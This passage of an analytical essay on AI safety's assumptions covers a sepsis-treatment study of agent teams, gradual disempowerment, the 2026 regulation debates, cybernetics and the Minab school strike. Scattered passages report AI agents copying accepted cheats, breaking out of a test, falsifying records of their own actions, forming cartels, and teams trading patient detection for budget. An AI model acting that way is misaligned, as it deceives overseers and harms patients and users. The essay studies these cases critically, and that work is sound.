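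*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious kind of failure. Claude models were asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

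A single agent usually chose more safely than a team made up of a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. With the three most capable models, the share of cases caught was 35, 36 and 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two weaker models, the gap was about 1 and 5 points. On a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles, the model with the 59-point gap had the smallest gap of all, 3 points. A good result on one task therefore did not guarantee a good result on another.

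This could happen without any agent wanting patients to die. The teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it, because it lay outside anyone's assigned part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but explained its advantage on the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The researchers tested only Claude models and used the single agent's choice as their standard of safety.

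The sepsis programs are failures of a group, since the same model did better alone. The Hugging Face break-in probably began with individual agents. Anderson points out that they would have been unlikely to find one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, but the group then gave them methods and an excuse. In Vaid's experiments, each agent had the weakness, and the group mostly created the conditions for it to appear. Tests of a single agent would have missed much of this. Yet these groups also differ from Drexler's separate services and Hanson's competing firms because their members are mostly copies of one model, so a weakness in one copy is very probably in the others too.

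### Values written in or learned from people

The belief that somebody has to write human values into a machine came from Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. It led researchers to think hard about how much an instruction leaves out. In Russell's example, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. The belief also made it seem natural that a machine would start out with no information about human life, whereas a language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. When Thorstad proposed the tumour plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, it refused and replied that the aim was to save lives.

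Bostrom had anticipated such answers in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that a machine might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they had given it. A model's answer about an imaginary case is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions, and those that copied an accepted cheat often justified it in their written reasoning on the grounds that the team had accepted such work before.

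That behaviour sounds more like a new employee's in a corrupt office than a paperclip maximiser's. Vaid had expected it from research on human conformity, because models learn from human text and human approval. The models seem to have learned a good deal of decency from human writing, along with some of the excuses people make, and writers who imagined an alien mind had not prepared people for either.

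Developers still write values into their models, but in ordinary prose. Anthropic describes how Claude should behave in a document it calls a constitution and uses in training. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Anthropic's training may partly explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

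Yudkowsky had also worried about what would happen if programmers got the goals wrong on the first try. So far companies have had many tries. They have released one model after another, now to more than a billion users, and changed the training when a model behaved badly. Anthropic blamed Claude's cartels on particular kinds of training, and when it removed those from a later model's training, the cartels disappeared. Such correction is the second feedback loop that Wiener wanted people to keep, and there is no time for it in the paperclip story. But people can correct only the faults they notice. In OpenAI's test, some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small successes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked.

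### Intelligence as a single quantity

Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation both treat intelligence as something a machine has more or less of. Transhumanists were used to thinking this way, since increasing intelligence was one of their aims. It helped them see decades early that AI might speed up AI research, but it also hid how uneven a real system's abilities can be. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

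*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people easily confuse: that AI can help with research, that better AI helps more, and that the process could keep going without people. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Better algorithms change how hard the next discovery is to find, and they make AI models more capable of helping to find it. Growth speeds up by itself if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent through these two effects combined. If the first effect raises the rate by 0.5 per cent and the second by 0.4, the total is 0.9 per cent, so discovery does not keep up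 with the algorithms and growth slows down. If the second effect rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1 per cent and growth speeds up.

To apply this to real systems, they combine scores from many tests into one index, keeping a single quantity for convenience. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a figure of about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. The calculation is rough because engineers may misjudge how much a tool helps them, and the 9 per cent figure has been rising. Progress in algorithms has also depended on increasing computing power, so a shortage of chips, electricity or money could hold it back, as Hanson would have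 expected.

These numbers weaken the argument in El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that nobody had observed any link in the chain from Good's explosion to Bostrom's catastrophe. He pointed out that models' yearly gains on a popular test of knowledge had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending had soared. But scores on that test cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains were bound to shrink as models neared the maximum. El Louadi also wrote that nobody had observed strategic awareness in AI systems, a claim that became hard to maintain eight months later, when OpenAI's agents organised themselves. He is still right that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion.

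If an acceleration does come, it might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that models would improve rapidly at making AI more efficient but much more slowly at other valuable work. An AI company could then see explosive gains on its own benchmarks while work in hospitals and on building sites changed very little.

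## Assumptions about politics and society

AI safety writers have often assumed that people will keep supplying the chips, electricity and money that AI systems need to help build their successors, though people could withhold them. Many have also treated politics as a failure of rivals to coordinate, expected a small group of experts to fix this for everyone, and written about "humanity" as if it were one party with shared interests. These assumptions affect who gets a say over AI.

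### Whether advanced AI is coming anyway

In 1983 Vinge wrote that people could be surer of the singularity than of the techniques that would produce it. By 1993 he had three reasons to expect it: technology kept accelerating, intelligent machines would design better ones, and the prize was so large that people would do anything to get it first. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the same pattern of argument in later writing on AI, including work by people who avoid the word "singularity".

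Fisher and Severini use Bostrom as an example. In *Superintelligence* he set aside Vinge's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts, concluding that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and only 31 per cent of those asked replied to the more recent survey. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents already believed in the singularity, in which case the results reflected that belief and were not new evidence for it.

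Such forecasts have a long history. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had extrapolated from the doubling of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth under competition always levels off, estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

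In January 2025 Fisher and Severini thought that people who expected AI to transform society had a heavy burden of proof. Progress since then has made that burden much lighter. According to the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the leading companies believed by July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. But a correct forecast of what companies will build doesn't show that nobody could have stopped them. Fisher and Severini conclude that if such AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

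The assumption that AI development can't be stopped is easiest to defend when only one country is trying to stop it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If China would carry on regardless, an American ban might change only who leads. This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that countries couldn't stop together. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty. The largest AI projects would be harder to hide than a bioweapons laboratory, because they need enormous data centres and specialised chips.

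Amodei's language has shifted over the year. In January, Amodei (2026) described humanity in *The Adolescence of Technology* as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". By November, Amodei (2026) was stressing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Much of the field assumes that powerful AI is certain to arrive and only the outcome is open, and under that assumption the two statements are consistent.

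### Politics as a coordination problem

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' predicament by its usual name, a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B each choose to slow down or race, and they score the results as follows, with the risk of disaster included.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
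| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A gets one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both slowed down. If a government reliably fines a company two points for racing, racing brings 2 instead of 4 when the other company slows down, and 0 instead of 2 when it races. Both companies then do better by slowing down. This works without either becoming more virtuous, but it requires someone to monitor both and punish cheats.

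Countries have no government above them. Bostrom's singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of a world order, would fill that gap. Bell and Taillandier explain that it could enforce treaties like a "global superintelligent Leviathan", a reference to the all-powerful sovereign that Thomas Hobbes thought people needed to keep them from fighting. It could be a world state but need not be. Bostrom expected posthumans, who would be more competent than people today, to design it to serve all the parties with a say in its construction. He also saw it as continuing a historical trend in which bands had merged into chiefdoms, then city states and nations, and nations had begun to form international organisations.

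In the meantime, Bostrom wanted to keep the existing powers in place. In 2020 he and two colleagues argued that anyone who dislikes large shifts in wealth and power should prefer continuity, with arrangements to share the benefits of superintelligence later. Bell and Taillandier contrast this with the socialist transhumanists of the 1920s, who wanted to abolish capitalism and the state system first.

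The case for a singleton, an enforcer that nobody could defy, is stronger than it may sound. States have faced the dilemma in the table with nuclear weapons for eighty years and have come close to disaster more than once. A singleton would end that danger.

The table takes the players and their scores as given, but much of politics is about who gets to play and what should count as a good score. The table leaves out the car workers in Wiener's letter to Reuther. If A and B agree to slow down and then automate every factory together, they have solved their coordination problem, but the workers still lose. Bostrom's phrase about parties with a say in the construction also leaves open who those parties are. Some libertarian transhumanists disliked the idea too, and Ben Goertzel called it "AI vanguardism".

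The counterculture had also hoped to do without politics, by withdrawing into communes. *Don't Be Evil* (Turner, 2017) traces Silicon Valley's faith in technology to the New Communalists and their retreat from politics. The singleton would instead end politics, but in both cases people would no longer need to argue with opponents they could not get rid of. Bell and Taillandier conclude that most transhumanists ultimately wanted a world without politics as we know it.

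### Experts and the people they speak for

Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead humanity into its new age. Bostrom and his colleagues took a milder view, wanting institutions to ensure that the right experts are "selected, listened to, and understood". Bell and Taillandier call the shared belief vanguardism, meaning that an enlightened elite identifies humanity's priorities and pursues them for everyone. Transformer similarly describes AI safety as a field built on the idea that a few very clever people with enough money and computing power could save the world without asking permission.

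People in the field worked quietly because they feared that publicity would start a race, and *Superintelligence*, which made the danger famous, did help to inspire OpenAI. The commentator Anton Leicht still opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a mass movement would use up both on causes such as stopping data centres. A 2025 poll supports part of his worry, since existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

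Experts can tell the public, at least roughly, how likely a model is to escape its developers' control, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk a stranger ought to bear for a benefit that may go to someone else. Many of them also have a stake in the answer. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for AI regulation, calls the field's attitude a kind of "anti-politics" and expects Congress to legislate for whichever groups turn up. Even Fisher and Severini, who want to broaden what counts as expertise, mostly propose adding philosophers, historians and political theorists.

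The habit of speaking for humanity makes this easier to overlook. In January Amodei wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", though that power goes first to a handful of companies. Transhumanists had long put the species before nations. That position was admirable in the 1920s and 1930s, when nationalism was the greater danger, and it still has force because extinction would kill rich and poor alike.

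But people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still want different things. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 2 per cent, and that without the delay AI would give a dying patient a 30 per cent chance of a cure. Even if they agree on those odds, the patient has good reason to oppose the delay and a healthy twenty-year-old has good reason to want it. Amodei feels the patient's side personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The risks to jobs are also uneven. Transformer cites a United Nations report that occupations dominated by women are almost twice as likely as those dominated by men to have high potential for automation, and notes that few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical roles.

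### The company as a ruthless optimiser

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies behave like this AI, pursuing a goal single-mindedly, growing exponentially, destroying competitors and ignoring the damage. He had found it odd that the imagined machines were brilliant but never considered whether their plan was a good idea, until he noticed that corporations lack this insight too. The people who run them may have it, he argues, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

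Chiang concludes that technologists sincerely fear superintelligence and have imagined a devil in their own image. He rejects the theory that companies spread this fear to distract people from their own conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had the most to gain from such a distraction, was relaxed about AI. Technologists prefer designing friendly machines to regulating industry, he suggests, because it is more fun.

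Chiang's argument is only partly right as history. Wiener wrote about the bottle factory in 1960 and Good about an intelligence explosion in 1965, before Silicon Valley had start-ups of the kind Chiang describes. The argument better explains why the story later appealed to investors and founders who had built companies that way, and why they imagined a better machine more readily than a stricter regulator.

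The comparison can also support the fear that Chiang wanted to explain away. If a company full of decent, intelligent people can keep doing harm because its incentives reward it, then intelligence offers little protection against a bad goal, as Bostrom had argued about machines. Chiang was also too quick to say that nobody needed to worry about Google's DeepMind, given what AI agents did in July 2026. He has kept his general view, saying in a later interview quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

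Unlike the strawberry machine, companies need workers, customers and a government that enforces their contracts, and each can make demands in return.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when institutions stop needing people. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People control them openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever their leaders might prefer.

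A government that depends on wage taxes illustrates the second kind of control. If those taxes fund 70% of its budget and half of the workers go on strike, it loses 35% of its budget and has to negotiate. If AI systems later do most of the work and wage taxes fund only 10% of the budget, the same strike costs the government 5%, and it can wait. If it has also automated its police and army, it no longer has to worry that police and soldiers will refuse to fire on the strikers. Elections may continue, but politicians have one less reason to respect the results.

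Every machine in this example may do exactly what its owner wants, without escaping or rebelling, so the technical research that would have saved Wiener's bottle maker gives little help. The outcome also doesn't require anyone to plan it, because an employer who refuses to automate may lose to one who does, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to lead to losses in others, since companies that no longer need workers can still pay for political campaigns and influence what people read.

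"Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others, corrects AI safety's assumptions from inside the field. Krueger is the professor who complained about the field's insularity. The paper keeps the concept of existential risk, which still applies because Bostrom's definition covers a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. But it locates the danger in the relationship between people and institutions rather than in a single machine, as Wiener's letter to Reuther and much of the labour movement had done long before. It does less to correct the assumption that humanity is a single group. The conference version is titled "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", although some people would lose their influence long before others, and the owners of the machines might gain for a long time.

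Gradual disempowerment may be easier to stop than Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue for its citizens. Rulers of several other oil states have used the money to govern without much consent. This suggests that institutions built before a windfall make a great difference, and voters still have time to build them for AI. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. That assumption is fair to question, because a society whose institutions are failing might also fail to keep its chip factories running. The philosopher Kasirzadeh has a related hypothesis that allows for more disorder, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event sets off a collapse. The version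 by Kulveit and colleagues does not require a collapse.

### Calls for regulation in 2026

The events of summer 2026 would have surprised the Extropians. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, and Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt. A week later *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

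The letter makes a prisoner's dilemma argument. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing everyone at once. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

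In September Amodei went further and called for a slower pace. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who once worked with Thiel at PayPal and now advises President Trump on AI, replied that the companies didn't need anyone's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic". His first answer is flawed because, as the table of scores shows, a company that slows down alone gets the worst result. Still, it was a fair challenge to companies whose leaders had presented themselves as unusually responsible. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone only seven months before.

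Amodei's November essay proposes legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government might also gain the power to block training or releases. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found that the essay had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, but the next day Axios reported that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also calling for limits.

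AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping competitors out. The charge is plausible for audits and evaluators. If they cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but half of a newcomer's $100 million budget. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because a leader that has to wait gives its rivals time to catch up. A company could also want both safety and protection from competitors, so proof of one motive would not rule out the other.

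Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking regulation is unnecessary and warns against leaving regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asks why the head of the company that is winning the race should set the pace. Regulatory capture is a reason to let other people write the rules, but Sacks needs a further argument to show that there should be no rules.

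Hostility to government is the part of the libertarian inheritance that has faded most. In 1999 Yudkowsky was ready to move his project abroad to evade regulation. In February 2026 he and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, at their institute in Berkeley. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) treats both longtermists and cyber-libertarians as opponents of democratic regulation, a description that now fits Sacks and Andreessen much better than it fits most of AI safety. The paper's charge that talk of artificial general intelligence makes private companies look like the rightful stewards of the future has held up better. In both the letter and Amodei's essay, people from the companies define the problem and ask the state to enforce a solution, while workers and voters have little part except as people the solution will protect.

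The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, starts from elected politicians instead. The libertarian magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objected that it would make today's AI a crime. The bill has not become law, and a ban in one country would not address Amodei's worry about authoritarian rivals. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the process Amodei wants to slow with his waiting period.

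## Older alternatives from computing and engineering

Amodei's waiting period and Casar's ban are both based on the idea that the danger comes from machines becoming too capable. Earlier engineers and critics saw different dangers. Some thought people understood too little about their own problems and that computers could help. Others blamed organisations, or people's willingness to let a program make moral choices.

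### Machines that extend people's abilities

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and colleague of Wiener's at MIT, recorded how he spent his working time. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for instance by looking up figures or plotting graphs. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) he proposed giving that work to a computer, while a person set the goals and judged the results. Turner quotes his hope that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

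Engelbart built the machines for such a partnership. According to Turner, Engelbart had read about aid projects that backfired, such as farming methods that produced food quickly but exhausted the soil, and concluded that people urgently needed better ways to handle complex problems. His main text, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), treats a person and their tools, language and training as one system that engineers can improve. His laboratory worked by "bootstrapping", in which the staff used each improvement in their software to help make the next. Good's intelligence explosion follows the same loop, except that machines make the improvements without people.

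On this view, software can do exactly what its owner wants and still fail. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads scans better than its doctors do, and five years later the doctors can no longer read scans without it. The hospital may be satisfied, but Engelbart would have counted the doctors' lost skill as a failure.

This framing received both funding and attention. The Defense Department's research agency paid for much of Engelbart's work from 1963, three thousand engineers watched his 1968 demonstration, and Xerox hired more than a dozen of his staff. Nearly every office now uses his mouse and hyperlinks. The framing lost influence because it is of little use for describing machines that don't need a human partner. Licklider conceded at the start that he expected machines to do most thinking alone eventually, and he guessed that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred.

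### The observer as part of the system

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson attended the first conferences on cybernetics. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), he described a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the cut left by the last one, so the process that guides the axe runs through the tree as well as the man's eyes, brain and muscles. Bateson thought engineers had forgotten this. *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design* (Dubberly and Pangaro, 2015) quotes an interview in which he complained to Brand that computer scientists study boxes with inputs and outputs. Wiener had studied the whole circuit, Bateson said, and "you are part of the bigger circuit".

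Heinz von Foerster, who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, called this idea second-order cybernetics, the study of systems that observe, to distinguish it from first-order cybernetics, the study of the systems being observed. He and his colleagues concluded that people who give a machine its purpose are also choosing a purpose of their own, and are responsible for that choice. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist who worked at the laboratory, added that people can do whatever they imagine but do not have to, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats advanced AI as inevitable.

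Suppose a reader clicks on 4 in 10 of the angry stories a news app offers. The app offers more of them, the reader gets used to them, and a year later the reader clicks on 8 in 10. An engineer who treats clicks as an input will conclude that the app has learned what the reader likes. Bateson would have said that the app and the reader had changed each other, and that the engineer had contributed by deciding to count clicks. Russell makes a similar point about such software in *Human Compatible*, so AI safety researchers did arrive at part of this idea, apparently independently.

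Bateson and von Foerster were at least as close to Brand's network as Drexler was. Gaian Systems' *Introduction to the Cybernetic Countercultures Intensive* describes Bateson as the network's leading figure from 1974, and records that Brand's foundation gave $10,000 of the Catalog's profits towards von Foerster's *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. Engelbart also knew Brand and had visited communes. A reader of Brand's magazine in 1975 could therefore have picked up either the idea of space colonies or Bateson's ideas. Because the counterculture included both, it can't by itself explain why AI safety followed the tradition of O'Neill and Drexler.

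Money is part of the explanation. Von Foerster's laboratory depended on military research grants, which Congress restricted around 1970, and it closed in the mid-1970s. Dubberly and Pangaro think that cybernetics as a whole peaked at about the same time and then crashed, as people in other fields absorbed its ideas and forgot where they came from. But second-order cybernetics was also less useful to engineers. Drexler's readers could calculate how fast a replicator would spread or design a laboratory to hold it. Von Foerster concluded in 1970 that the environment contains no information, because observers create it. This may be defensible philosophy, but it gives an engineer little help with a practical task such as testing brakes.

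### Stafford Beer and Chile's Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied Ashby's law to organisations. A head office cannot respond to everything that happens in its factories, so in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he advised it to let them regulate themselves and to step in only when they could not cope. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official in Salvador Allende's socialist government, invited him to try this on Chile's newly nationalised industries. The project was called Cybersyn, and it was meant to work as follows:

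1. Each factory sent a few daily figures, such as output and absenteeism, to Santiago by telex.
2. A computer there compared them with the usual range and looked for early signs of trouble.
3. It warned the factory's own managers first and gave them a set time to deal with the problem.
4. If they failed, the warning went up one level, and it reached the national government only if every level below had failed.

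This partly answered Hayek, because Beer's planners didn't try to collect all the knowledge an economy needs. But a warning that a factory is short of tin doesn't show whether the tin would be more useful elsewhere, and Hayek's prices do.

The system's only serious test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring the government down. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and to direct the trucks that were still running. This helped, but mostly because of the telex machines, since the software was unfinished. Eden Medina's history of the project, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), finds that workers had little say in a system that was supposed to give them more power.

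The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, which ended the project before anyone could find out how well Beer's framing worked. The biologist Francisco Varela also had to leave Chile, and Gaian Systems describes how von Foerster introduced him to Brand's circle.

Beer later summed up his approach in the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. By this standard, a welfare office that mostly takes money from sick and elderly people exists to do that, whatever its officials intend. The maxim is too strong if taken literally, because a hospital where a tenth of the patients die does not exist to kill them, but it is still a useful warning against accepting an organisation's own account of its goals.

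### Decisions that computers should not make

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. His secretary knew how simple it was, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give certain decisions to computers at all.

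His first reason was that computers could not understand people, because they had not grown up in a family or lived with a human body. He concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". As the word "now" indicates, this conclusion depended on the state of the technology, and later advances have weakened it considerably. His second reason, which no improvement in AI refutes, was that a computer should not act as a judge or a therapist even if it could do the job, because a person in trouble is owed the attention of somebody who can understand them and answer for the decision.

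However, the second argument could lead to more wrongful imprisonments. Suppose that in 1,000 trials human judges would wrongly imprison 50 people and a program only 30. Anyone who keeps the program out of court has to justify the 20 additional wrongful imprisonments. Weizenbaum could answer that a judge has to give reasons and can be removed, whereas nobody may be able to say why the program convicted anyone. This accountability has some value, but he gave no method for deciding how much.

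Of these alternatives, Weizenbaum's book comes closest to having been excluded. He kept his post at MIT and had many readers, but leading AI researchers rejected his argument that some decisions should not be left to computers. John McCarthy, who named the field, called the book "moralistic and incoherent". The founders of AI safety were no more likely to adopt the argument. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would have given a machine a moral decision affecting all of humanity, and his concern was how to make it decide well. European data protection law is closer to Weizenbaum's position, since it gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone.

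### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, investigated the accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. In some cases the operator had typed the wrong treatment and corrected it within about eight seconds, too quickly for the software to register the change. The machine then fired a powerful beam without the equipment that was supposed to spread it.

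Leveson and a colleague found many problems besides that error, which a programmer could have corrected. An older model had the same error but hurt nobody, because a separate electrical safeguard cut off the beam. The manufacturer had removed such safeguards from the newer model and trusted the software. Operators saw so many cryptic error messages that they had learned to continue despite them. The company at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

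Leveson's main book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. For example, a Mars lander was lost in 1999, probably because its sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing signal and switched off the engines. The sensors and the software both worked as designed. From Ashby, she took four things that anyone controlling a process must have: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result, and an accurate model of the process. After an accident, she looks for which of these were missing at every level, from the person at the keyboard to the company's managers and the regulator.

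Engineers call this approach system safety, and it never declined in aviation or nuclear power. It played little part in early AI safety, whose founders came from mailing lists and philosophy departments and were thinking about a machine that had no operators, managers or regulator to examine. The method is also limited when a machine may tamper with the feedback its overseers receive, because they then need to know what it is trying to do, which is what alignment researchers study. The Therac-25 did not try to deceive anyone, but some of the agents in OpenAI's July test tried to falsify records of their actions.

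### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation, so most of what follows comes from press reports that rely on unnamed officials.

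The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026) says an American intelligence database still listed it as a military facility and nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the systems that held it were not connected. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Palantir, which makes the targeting software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault.

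That software, the Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into a single picture and proposes which unit should attack a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also included Anthropic's Claude, whose role is disputed. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not directly create targets, and Baker says language models in Maven only summarise documents and answer queries.

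The people Albergotti (2026) interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the analysts who compile target lists years in advance. They thought AI might even have prevented the strike, because a simple search would have found the school in Iranian business listings. These accounts can be partly reconciled, since the military may have relied too much on AI to process targets quickly and used it too little to check them.

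Alignment and system safety would direct an investigator to different questions about the same reports.

| Reported problem | What alignment would examine | What system safety would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Whether a model presented an old record as if it were certain | Who had to recheck records, and why an unchecked one could still lead to a strike |
| The ignored warning | Whether a model had access to the note and failed to mention it | Why the analyst's note had no route to the people approving targets |
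| Reliance on the tool | Whether the tool pursued what its users wanted, or only a large number of targets | How long each reviewer had, and whether refusing a target was easy |

The questions about alignment are worth asking. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to produce as many potential targets as possible. If so, they resemble Wiener's example of a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. But if the software only passed on an entry labelled "military facility", it did what its users asked, and a perfectly obedient machine would have sent the missiles to the same place.

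Earlier mistakes also support the case for system safety. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which had recently moved. The State Department knew the new address, but the military's database did not include it, and Baker recounts how an analyst who telephoned with doubts failed to stop the attack. This was almost the same error as the one at Minab, made without a language model. Rebecca Crootof likewise argues in Lawfare that the problem at Minab was the Pentagon's conduct rather than the presence of AI.

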